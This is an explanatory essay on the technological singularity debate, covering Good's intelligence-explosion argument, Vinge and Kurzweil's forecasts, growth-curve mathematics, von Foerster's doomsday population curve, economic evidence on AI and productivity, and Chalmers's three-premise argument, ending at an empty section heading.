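# The Singularity Debate: Whether AI Will Bring a Sudden Break in History

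## What "the Singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity, usually called "the Singularity", is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that nobody could predict life afterwards from life before. In most versions, this happens because artificial intelligence becomes able to design better machines, and people no longer control the pace of progress. Scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, but much of the disagreement arises because people use the same word for several claims that could be true or false independently.

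The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics it is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when it grows without limit near x = 0. In physics it is the centre of a black hole, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, "our ability to predict the future would break down". The Long Now Foundation quotes this line to explain the metaphor. The event horizon surrounds the singularity, and light inside this boundary cannot escape. In the debate about technology, the word has been used for two different ideas, a quantity that becomes infinite and a failure of prediction.

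### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is secondhand. It appears in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found computer science and died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how technology and ways of life were changing faster and faster. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He was paraphrasing, and he did not record which of them had said what. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function swings so wildly that it comes close to every possible value. Ulam did not say whether von Neumann meant anything so exact, and he did not mention machines more intelligent than people.

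That thought was developing separately, partly in von Neumann's own work. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI, quotes his 1949 lectures on automata, or self-operating machines. Von Neumann thought that an automaton below a critical size can build only simpler automata. Above that size, the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1951) similarly guessed that a machine would probably go from being man's inferior to his superior if it could do its own programming.

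Good set out the full argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

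Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary abilities would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable, without giving a calculation, that its builders could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He valued the result at a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, though he admitted that the value might be negative.

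Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If every machine can design a better one, the improvements continue, but their total may still be limited. For example, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each half the last, never add up to more than 20. Each improvement might also take longer than the one before. Good needed the gains to stay the same size or the intervals between them to shrink, and he argued for neither. Much of the later dispute is about whether repeated improvements would lead to an intelligence explosion.

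Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, joined von Neumann's word to Good's argument. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in its *Singularity* entry, compares the arrival of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole, and says history would pass through a transition that we cannot see into. Vinge (1993) gave the idea its standard form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, which defined it as the moment when we have to throw out our existing models because "a new reality rules".

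Vinge saw AI as only one possible route to greater-than-human intelligence. Computer networks might "wake up" as a single intelligence, people might merge with their computers closely enough to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. In each case, greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence. Vinge compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such trials much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from animals.

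Vinge held that even spectacular technology would not amount to the Singularity without greater-than-human minds. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote, and he thought that von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress. He also described a future in which the Singularity never comes. In that future, engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, the performance curves level off, and people enjoy a golden age that is also the end of progress.

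Vernor Vinge's claim that prediction would fail came from his work as a science-fiction writer. He reported that writers in the field had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not imagine. He also distinguished "weak" from "strong" superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind running very fast, while a strongly superhuman one differs in quality. He doubted, for example, that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. A failure of prediction is much more plausible with strongly superhuman minds, because weakly superhuman ones would resemble clever people with plenty of time, and we know a fair amount about what such people do.

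Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularised the word with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to Bostrom (2009), Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends in several high-tech fields and predicted a singularity before the middle of this century. He presented the singularity as an event that can be dated, rather than a point beyond which prediction fails.

### Several claims under one name

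Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit working on the risks of AI, complained that people were mashing distinct theories into "Singularity paste". In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), he separated them and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

Kurzweil's school of thought is called accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago and the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. In the strong version, change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and we can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

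Yudkowsky named the second school the Event Horizon and attributed it to Vinge. On this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, so once technology improves on the brain, the future will differ in kind from anything we know. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart. For example, to predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, you would have to play at its level.

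The idea of an intelligence explosion is associated with Good and Yudkowsky. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, would arrive before physical limits halted progress.

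Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecaster is predicting what smarter minds will do, which is impossible on the strong Event Horizon view. The forecaster is also assuming that the old pace continues after those minds take over the work, which contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion.

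A person can therefore hold one of these views and reject the others. Good drew no trend line, and his argument could be sound even if technology had advanced at a constant rate until someone switched on the first machine of the right kind. Someone who believes in the explosion can also doubt that there is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. I may have no idea what move Deep Blue will make next and still be confident that it will beat me, and broad forecasts like that might survive the arrival of superintelligence. And a reader can accept Kurzweil's claim that technology has accelerated for centuries and will continue to do so, without believing that it will run away at any point.

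Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, counted nine meanings in the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, with the same three as the main groupings. One of the others is the point on an S-shaped curve where growth is fastest and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Another is a crisis of complexity, in which a society becomes more interconnected and productive but also less stable, until it reaches a breaking point. Sandberg also noted that writers disagree about whether the event would be local, with one system or small group pulling ahead, or would involve the whole economy.

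One of the models in his survey produces a singularity without any acceleration. In it, human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If machines start at zero and gain ten points a year, and all humans score between 100 and 105, the machines stay below every human for ten years. They then pass through the entire human range in six months, without speeding up. The result is superintelligence, and perhaps Vinge's wall, without an intelligence explosion.

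More recent writers on AI often treat these terms as a causal chain. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement (a system improving its own capacity to improve) as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. This is a fair account of what Good and Yudkowsky had in mind, but it leaves out Kurzweil's long curves of technological progress, which rise for centuries through human invention.

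These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. Historical data are relevant to accelerating change, but Sandberg judged that they probably cannot support or refute the other two main ideas, including Good's, which concern a kind of mind that has never existed.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument is about the shapes of growth curves. Growth is exponential when the doubling time is constant. Something that doubles every ten years is 4 times its original size after twenty years and 1,024 times after a century. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date.

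Now let each doubling take half as long as the last. The first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half. The total time is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20 years,

so infinitely many doublings fit into twice the first interval. After ten doublings the quantity is again 1,024 times its original size, but only about 19.98 years have gone by, and the rest of the infinite series has to fit into the remaining week. This is hyperbolic growth. The formula is X(t) = 20/(20 − t), with X starting at 1, and at year 20 it requires a division by zero.

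A shrinking doubling time leads to infinity at a finite date only if the intervals shrink quickly enough. If the doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, growth speeds up forever, but the total time also grows without limit, so the quantity never reaches infinity.

Economists write the general case as X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ the rate at which it grows, g a constant, and φ a measure of how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential when φ equals 1 and slower than exponential when φ is below 1. When φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date, and the example above is the case φ = 2. Even at φ = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before, so if the first takes ten years, X becomes infinite after roughly 149 years. Sandberg considered the most solid finding of his survey to be that even small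 increasing returns can produce radical growth.

Hardly anyone thinks that a real quantity will become infinite. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen took this as a reason to rule out values of φ above 1. Sandberg, who quotes them, disagreed. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, and physicists conclude that the law applies only within a limited range. Similarly, a growth model might be right about the decades before its singularity, and some other process would take over where the model predicts infinity.

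I think Sandberg is right about that, but if the formula must fail before the date it gives, we can't use it to predict when it will fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and titled their paper "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026", after the day the curve reached infinity. Population stopped following the curve around 1970, more than 50 years before that date.

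### What "discontinuity" can mean

People on all sides disagree about whether the Singularity would be a discontinuity, a word that can also mean different things. If some measure of machine ability has doubled every year, a discontinuity in the strict mathematical sense would mean that the measure becomes infinite, which almost nobody predicts. A more modest discontinuity would be a jump above the trend. For example, the measure might rise eightfold in a week, equal to three years' progress at the old pace, and then perhaps go back to doubling yearly.

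The growth rate can also change without a jump. If the doubling time falls from a year to a month, the curve bends sharply but has no gap. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this has happened before. In work that Sandberg reviews, Hanson fitted the history of world output with three exponential growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Another shift on that scale would bring the doubling time down to weeks.

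Finally, a limit on prediction need not show up on the curve. Ability might keep doubling every year as before and pass the level at which people can follow what the machines are doing. Prediction can also break down without superhuman minds. Sandberg describes a market model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand adjust to each other in turn. For some settings, prices become chaotic and small errors in our knowledge of the starting point grow exponentially, so forecasts soon fail.

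Disagreements about the Singularity can be about different claims. Kurzweil reads the historical record as continuing acceleration, while the forecaster Theodore Modis, one of his critics, reads it as an S-curve. Good's successors and their critics dispute whether machines that improve machines would gain speed or run into diminishing returns. Yudkowsky and Hanson both expect very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky has argued that it would come as a sudden leap by a single system, and Hanson that it would be more gradual and spread across the economy. Others dismiss the whole subject as "geek religion", a phrase Yudkowsky attributed to people who he thought had not taken in any of the three theses.

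## The case from long-run acceleration, and what the growth record shows

Accelerating change is the version of the Singularity that can be tested against historical records. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology continues biological evolution and that both speed up because each stage produces better methods for the next stage to use. For instance, engineers now use computers to design computers. He also described a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful, so the growth rate itself increases.

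His main evidence was the price of computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

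Kurzweil granted that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argued that when one technology nears its limit another takes over, so the long-run curve keeps rising. He therefore expected Moore's law to end by 2019 without much consequence, because three-dimensional chips would succeed flat ones. This is the strongest part of his case. Showing that a particular kind of chip is near its physical limits does not refute him, since four earlier technologies also reached theirs.

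Kurzweil also wrote the argument as two equations. Computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these give exponential growth, the case φ = 1 in the equation X′ = gX^φ. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, g rises over time and growth becomes "double exponential", with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. Computing power is still finite on every date, and he accepted that his Singularity is growth too fast for unaided people to follow, not a mathematical break.

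The second equation is the doubtful one. It implies that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, even after engineers have made the easy discoveries. Most of Kurzweil's critics deny this implication in one form or another.

### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

To connect cheaper computing to human-level AI, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023. The estimate is crude, but if price-performance doubles every year, even a figure a thousand times too low would put the date off by only ten years.

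Ray Kurzweil considered hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI, and he thought the most promising source of software was the brain itself. He expected that by 2030 tiny robots travelling through the capillaries would scan it from inside. Once a machine reached human level, he thought it would soon go further, because computers are faster than neurons and can copy a learned skill in seconds. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, gives his two best-known dates. By 2029 he expects an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do", and by 2045 he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

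The writer Kevin Kelly objected that the steep part of an exponential curve always seems to lie just ahead, wherever one stands, so the Singularity is "always near". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that the metaphor refers to a black hole's event horizon and not to a point of infinity. This reading doesn't require growth to become infinite, but it gives little support for 2045 as the date. In his 2005 book he chose that year because the machine intelligence added each year would by then be a billion times all the human intelligence of his day. The curve gives no reason to prefer a billion to a million or a trillion.

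In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates. He tied the law more closely to information technologies, where each advance makes the next one easier, and reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when his 2005 book appeared. That is a doubling roughly every 16 months, but the formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines in 2001 implies a much larger rise of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. The price of computing has kept falling exponentially through changes of technology, as he said it would, but the rate of decline has not increased as his double-exponential curve implied.

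### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who also funded a large brain-research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They pointed out that the law of accelerating returns describes past progress and is not a law of physics, so the trend could end. Their main argument was that we were unlikely to have the software for human-level AI by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises three ways to get that software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed in time.

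The "complexity brake" is their reason for doubting the first. A deeper theory in physics often makes the subject simpler, but closer study of the brain has revealed more variation among neurons and more structure to explain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces a passage in which they wrote that the brain's neural structure is "getting harder" to understand "as we learn more". If so, knowledge does not grow in proportion to the tools for acquiring it, and Kurzweil's second equation fails for brain science, the field he was relying on.

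In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was mocking. He argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because its design has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that perhaps half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from a modest set of instructions, repeated many times and then adjusted by experience. He also compared brain science to the genome project, which had read only about one per cent of the genome halfway through its schedule. Sceptics took this as failure, but at one per cent the project needed only seven more doublings to finish.

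The genome argument is weaker than it looks. In 2010 the biologist P. Z. Myers objected to an earlier version of it on the grounds that a genome doesn't describe a brain. It specifies proteins, and a brain develops through the interactions of those proteins with one another and with their surroundings. A short genome can therefore produce a brain that takes a very long time to understand. The comparison with the genome project also assumes that progress in understanding the brain can be measured the way progress in reading a genome can. A genome has a known length, so researchers can tell when they have read one per cent of it, but nobody can say what one per cent of an understanding of the brain would be.

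Both sides of the dispute gave most of their attention to a route that AI developers have not taken. The leading systems of the 2020s are neural networks trained on huge quantities of text, and their builders did not wait for a map of the brain. They took the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, building from scratch, which the two had some reason to dismiss in 2011, given the record of AI research. Kurzweil came closer to what happened, because in 2001 he had suggested, in addition to brain scanning, that people would train neural networks to read and then have them read all of the world's literature. The complexity brake may well hold for neuroscience, but it has turned out to matter much less for AI than Allen and Greaves thought.

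### S-curves and chosen milestones

Modis objects more generally that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and that exponential growth is often the early part of an S-curve. The two are very hard to tell apart at the start. For example, if a quantity starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000, the S-curve reaches 31 by the time pure exponential growth would have reached 32. Five doublings later, the exponential is at 1,024 and the S-curve is at about 506.

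In 2002 Modis collected lists of major turning points in the history of the universe, life and civilisation from scientists and reference works, and merged them into 28 milestones. He found that an S-curve fitted their spacing at least as well as an exponential, and that the rate of change was near its peak and would soon begin to fall. In 2005 Kurzweil used the same collection as evidence that change would keep accelerating.

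Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by arguing that when one technology levels off, another takes over. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can itself be an S-curve, with a higher ceiling. Kurzweil does not really deny this. In the 2001 essay he acknowledged that matter and energy can support only so much computation, and he put that limit a couple of centuries away. So they disagree about how high the ceiling is, and the shape of the curve so far cannot settle that.

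Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, claimed in 2005 that the decline in innovation had already begun. He counted more than 7,000 important innovations in a standard chronology of science and technology, divided the number in each period by world population, and found that the rate peaked in 1873. American patents per head peaked in the 1910s. Kurzweil called the list arbitrary. Because world population rose from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.5 billion in 2005, innovations per person could fall by three quarters while the number of innovations each year still went up. Huebner's figures, if they are sound, suggest that each discovery now takes more people. That counts against Kurzweil's second equation but is compatible with rapid change as long as the number of researchers keeps rising.

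The choice of events can also make history appear to accelerate when it did not. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking points that fit the curves he wanted. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, his reply on Edge, Kurzweil said the trends become clearer as he adds more machines. He asked whether Lanier really thought that some calculator of 1901 had better price-performance than a computer of 2001.

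This is a good answer for computing, since speed and price are measurable and nobody has found machines that depart from the trend. It doesn't help with the milestones, because people remember the recent past in more detail. A list that gives one entry to the Cambrian explosion and separate entries to the telephone, the computer and the World Wide Web will show events clustering near the present. A historian compiling such a list in 1900 would probably have found them clustering near 1900. Modis's S-curve has the same defect because it uses the same kind of list.

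Kurzweil's measure of general progress is even less rigorous. He wrote that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, because the rate doubles every decade. A smooth doubling every decade gives about 14,800 years. His figure results from applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. A more serious problem is that there is no way to measure a "year of progress", so we can't check whether the rate doubled in the 2010s.

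### The population that was to become infinite in 2026

Population and economic output can at least be measured, and estimates of both cover thousands of years. The boldest extrapolation from such figures is the doomsday curve that von Foerster published in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, and the date it predicted has now passed.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows the growth of a population, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different. They can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment and might grow faster. They made the growth rate rise with a power of the population, N. With the constants fitted to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, the solution is

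N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola of the earlier example, with φ about 2.

The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7 per cent over two thousand years. Von Foerster and his two co-authors calculated that Napoleon could have found the date to within 30 years from the evidence available to him. Their own margin was five and a half years either way. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

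The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual figures. The actual figures for 1960 and 1970 come from the World Bank series in FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and the 2025 figure comes from the United Nations projection in StatisticsTimes' *world population* (2025).

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
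|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 billion | 3.02 billion | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1970 | 3.31 billion | 3.68 billion | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.23 billion | 72% | 0.84% |

The formula was 7 per cent too low in 1960 and 10 per cent too low in 1970, because the population grew even faster than the doomsday curve over that decade. The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987, but the growth rate had already peaked. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, from Our World in Data, reports that the rate peaked at over 2 per cent in 1963 and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020, while the formula required it to rise every year. The population stayed above the curve until about 1993 because of the lead it had built up in the 1960s, and then the two separated quickly. By the middle of 2025 the formula gave 16 times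 the actual population.

Von Foerster's equation assumes that people have more surviving children as they get better at dealing with their environment. That was roughly true while hunger and disease kept numbers down. In the twentieth century people became richer, healthier and better educated, and chose to have smaller families, even though the world had not run out of food or room. *Population When You Were Born*, a site that uses United Nations data, puts world fertility at 5.31 children per woman in 1963 and 2.23 in 2026.

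Von Foerster would not have been astonished. The 1960 paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to keep the average family at a little above two children. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and meant to show that people should limit population growth before the planet's limits did it for them. On that reading, the lesson is about the limits of extrapolation, since twenty centuries of data fitted the formula but contained no sign that its central mechanism was about to stop working.

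In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained the long acceleration as a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The last link broke when families shrank, and extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors. Scott Alexander applied this explanation to AI in an essay broadcast by the SSC Podcast (2019), crediting most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that if machines can do research, wealth can buy researchers again, which would restore the loop. The argument gives a reason why hyperbolic growth might return, but it also means that the old curve can't be used as evidence that it will, since that now depends on whether machines can take the place of the missing inventors.

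### Growth modes and hyperbolas in economic history

Economic output kept accelerating for longer than population because income per person also rose after about 1800. Hanson models this history as the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady doubling time. Each new mode starts as a negligible part of the economy and takes over because it grows faster, so the model accounts for the acceleration without output becoming infinite at any date. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming.

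Hanson's estimate of 6.3 years for the industrial doubling time is hard to accept, because it means growth of 11.6 per cent a year, which the world economy has never reached. In later writing he used about 15 years. On that figure, the industrial economy grows about 60 times as fast as the farming economy did, and another jump of 60 to 250 times would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause of such a jump was machines able to do most human work. He later used the same picture of an economy-wide change in his debate with Yudkowsky about sudden take-off.

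Hanson's forecast rests on two transitions, which are too few to give a reliable estimate of the size of the next one, and his model contains no mechanism that determines when a new mode should begin. The growth record better supports a more modest conclusion. The growth rate of the world economy has changed by a factor of 60 or more at least once, so the steadiness of recent growth is not enough to show that another such change is impossible.

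David Roodman, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve to the same history in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His data on gross world product, the total output of everyone on Earth, run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. As in von Foerster's model, growth speeds up as the total rises, but Roodman added random shocks. This let him simulate a range of possible futures and check how surprising each past observation was, given the model. Nearly all the simulated paths went to infinity, and the median date was 2047.

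Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the economy may be unstable over long periods, contrary to the textbook picture of steady growth, and not as something that would really happen. When he added natural resources that people can use up, the economy in the model could collapse as well as explode. He also found that the real economy grew faster than the model predicted after the Industrial Revolution and more slowly in recent decades.

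The slowdown matters because the early part of Roodman's series is largely a population series. Scholars have no direct record of output for most of the twelve thousand years, so they estimate the population and assume that people lived close to subsistence. The curve Roodman fitted therefore depends a good deal on the loop that broke in the 1960s. Since then, world output has grown by roughly 3 or 4 per cent a year without a rising trend. This is consistent with Hanson's picture, in which growth within a mode is steady, but each further decade of steady growth is harder to explain with a single hyperbola.

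William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, asked what an approaching singularity would look like in modern statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argues that whether growth speeds up depends on how easily information can replace other things. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people then buy more than twice as much of it, computing takes a growing share of all spending. Because it is the fastest-improving part of the economy, overall growth speeds up as it comes to make up most of the economy. If people buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and the economy depends more and more on whatever improves slowly, such as housing or nursing, however cheap computing becomes.

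On the consumer side, Nordhaus found that spending had not shifted towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. On the production side, he looked for signs that machines were replacing labour quickly enough to cause an explosion in growth, including faster productivity growth, a faster build-up of capital and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of these signs were absent. Capital's share had risen, but so slowly that it would take on the order of a century to reach the threshold if the trend continued. He concluded that the Singularity was not near.

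These tests address the question more directly than curve-fitting does, because each checks a mechanism. Their weakness is that the data end before AI systems became useful for much office work. Nordhaus measured how well older kinds of computers could replace people, and the dispute is about whether newer ones can do it better.

### AI and output so far

More recent figures show that AI has had a large effect on spending and a small one on productivity. Spending on American data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2½ per cent of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the boom. He found that by the third quarter of 2026 the construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about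 0.3 per cent, because the United States imports about three quarters of the extra investment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom had raised GDP by 0.6 per cent.

Both figures measure demand, the money people are spending because of AI. A singularity would have to come from the supply side, with the same people and machines producing much more. Furman left such productivity gains out of his simulation because the signs of them were "debatable and not large".

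Others disagree about how to read those signs. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw a turning point in 2025, when American productivity growth roughly doubled. Brynjolfsson expects a J-curve, in which firms lose output while they reorganise around a new technology and then benefit from it. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff study *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cites a measure of productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It reports that this measure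 grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5 per cent.

Weak productivity figures are hard to interpret because, under the J-curve, they would appear for a while whether or not large gains were coming. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (冯, 2026) reports that Furman told the Chinese financial outlet Yicai that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to use AI well and were gaining a lot from it. Furman is fairly optimistic. His best guess is that American productivity growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, though he rejected the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. At 2.5 per cent, output per hour doubles in 28 years instead of 47. That would be very good for the American economy, but output per hour would still grow more slowly than it did in the two decades after the Second World War.

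## The case for an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion starts from I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. Because the argument does not start from a trend, productivity figures cannot show whether an explosion is coming. Other writers have since turned Good's few sentences into explicit premises, which makes it easier to see what a critic has to deny.

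### Chalmers's three premises

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, set the argument out most carefully. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are:

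1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because, if it covered every possible obstacle, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. If clever machines turned out to be bad at designing cleverer ones, that would not count as a defeater, because the third premise would be false.

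Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Some philosophers deny that a computer could have a mind, however well it imitated one. Chalmers set that objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that acts superintelligently will change the world whether or not it is conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

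The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since doing it better would not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has the same drawback, because a more accurate simulation only copies the brain more closely. Machine learning, which produces today's leading systems, is a better candidate because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. A critic who rejects the premise has to hold that human intelligence is close to an upper limit, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop at exactly our own level.

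The explosion depends on the third premise. Suppose the first AI+ surpasses its creators by some margin, and every system can build a successor that surpasses it by at least the same margin. If the margin is 10 per cent, intelligence rises a hundredfold within 49 generations. But if each gain is half the last, intelligence soon levels off, a possibility Good overlooked.

The constant margin assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the "proportionality thesis" and thought it the most promising target for opponents. In its defence, he pointed out that Alan Turing differed only modestly from an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. The example shows that small differences between designers can have large effects, but it does not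 show that these differences compound, because Turing's computers were not better than he was at designing computers.

If gains in intelligence are limited, gains in speed might partly make up for it. Suppose that designers need two years of thinking to double the speed of computers. Once the designers are themselves computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed grows hyperbolically until it reaches physical limits. Chalmers thought that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

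Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who doubt that "intelligence" is a single measurable thing. The argument requires only that some ability can improve itself, as programming ability might, and that abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise with it. A critic can object that no ability may amplify itself for long, that machines might become superb programmers but remain mediocre at everything else, or that people or machines may choose not to go on. Chalmers thought such a choice was the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. But when he raised the possibility with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

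### The symposium of 2012

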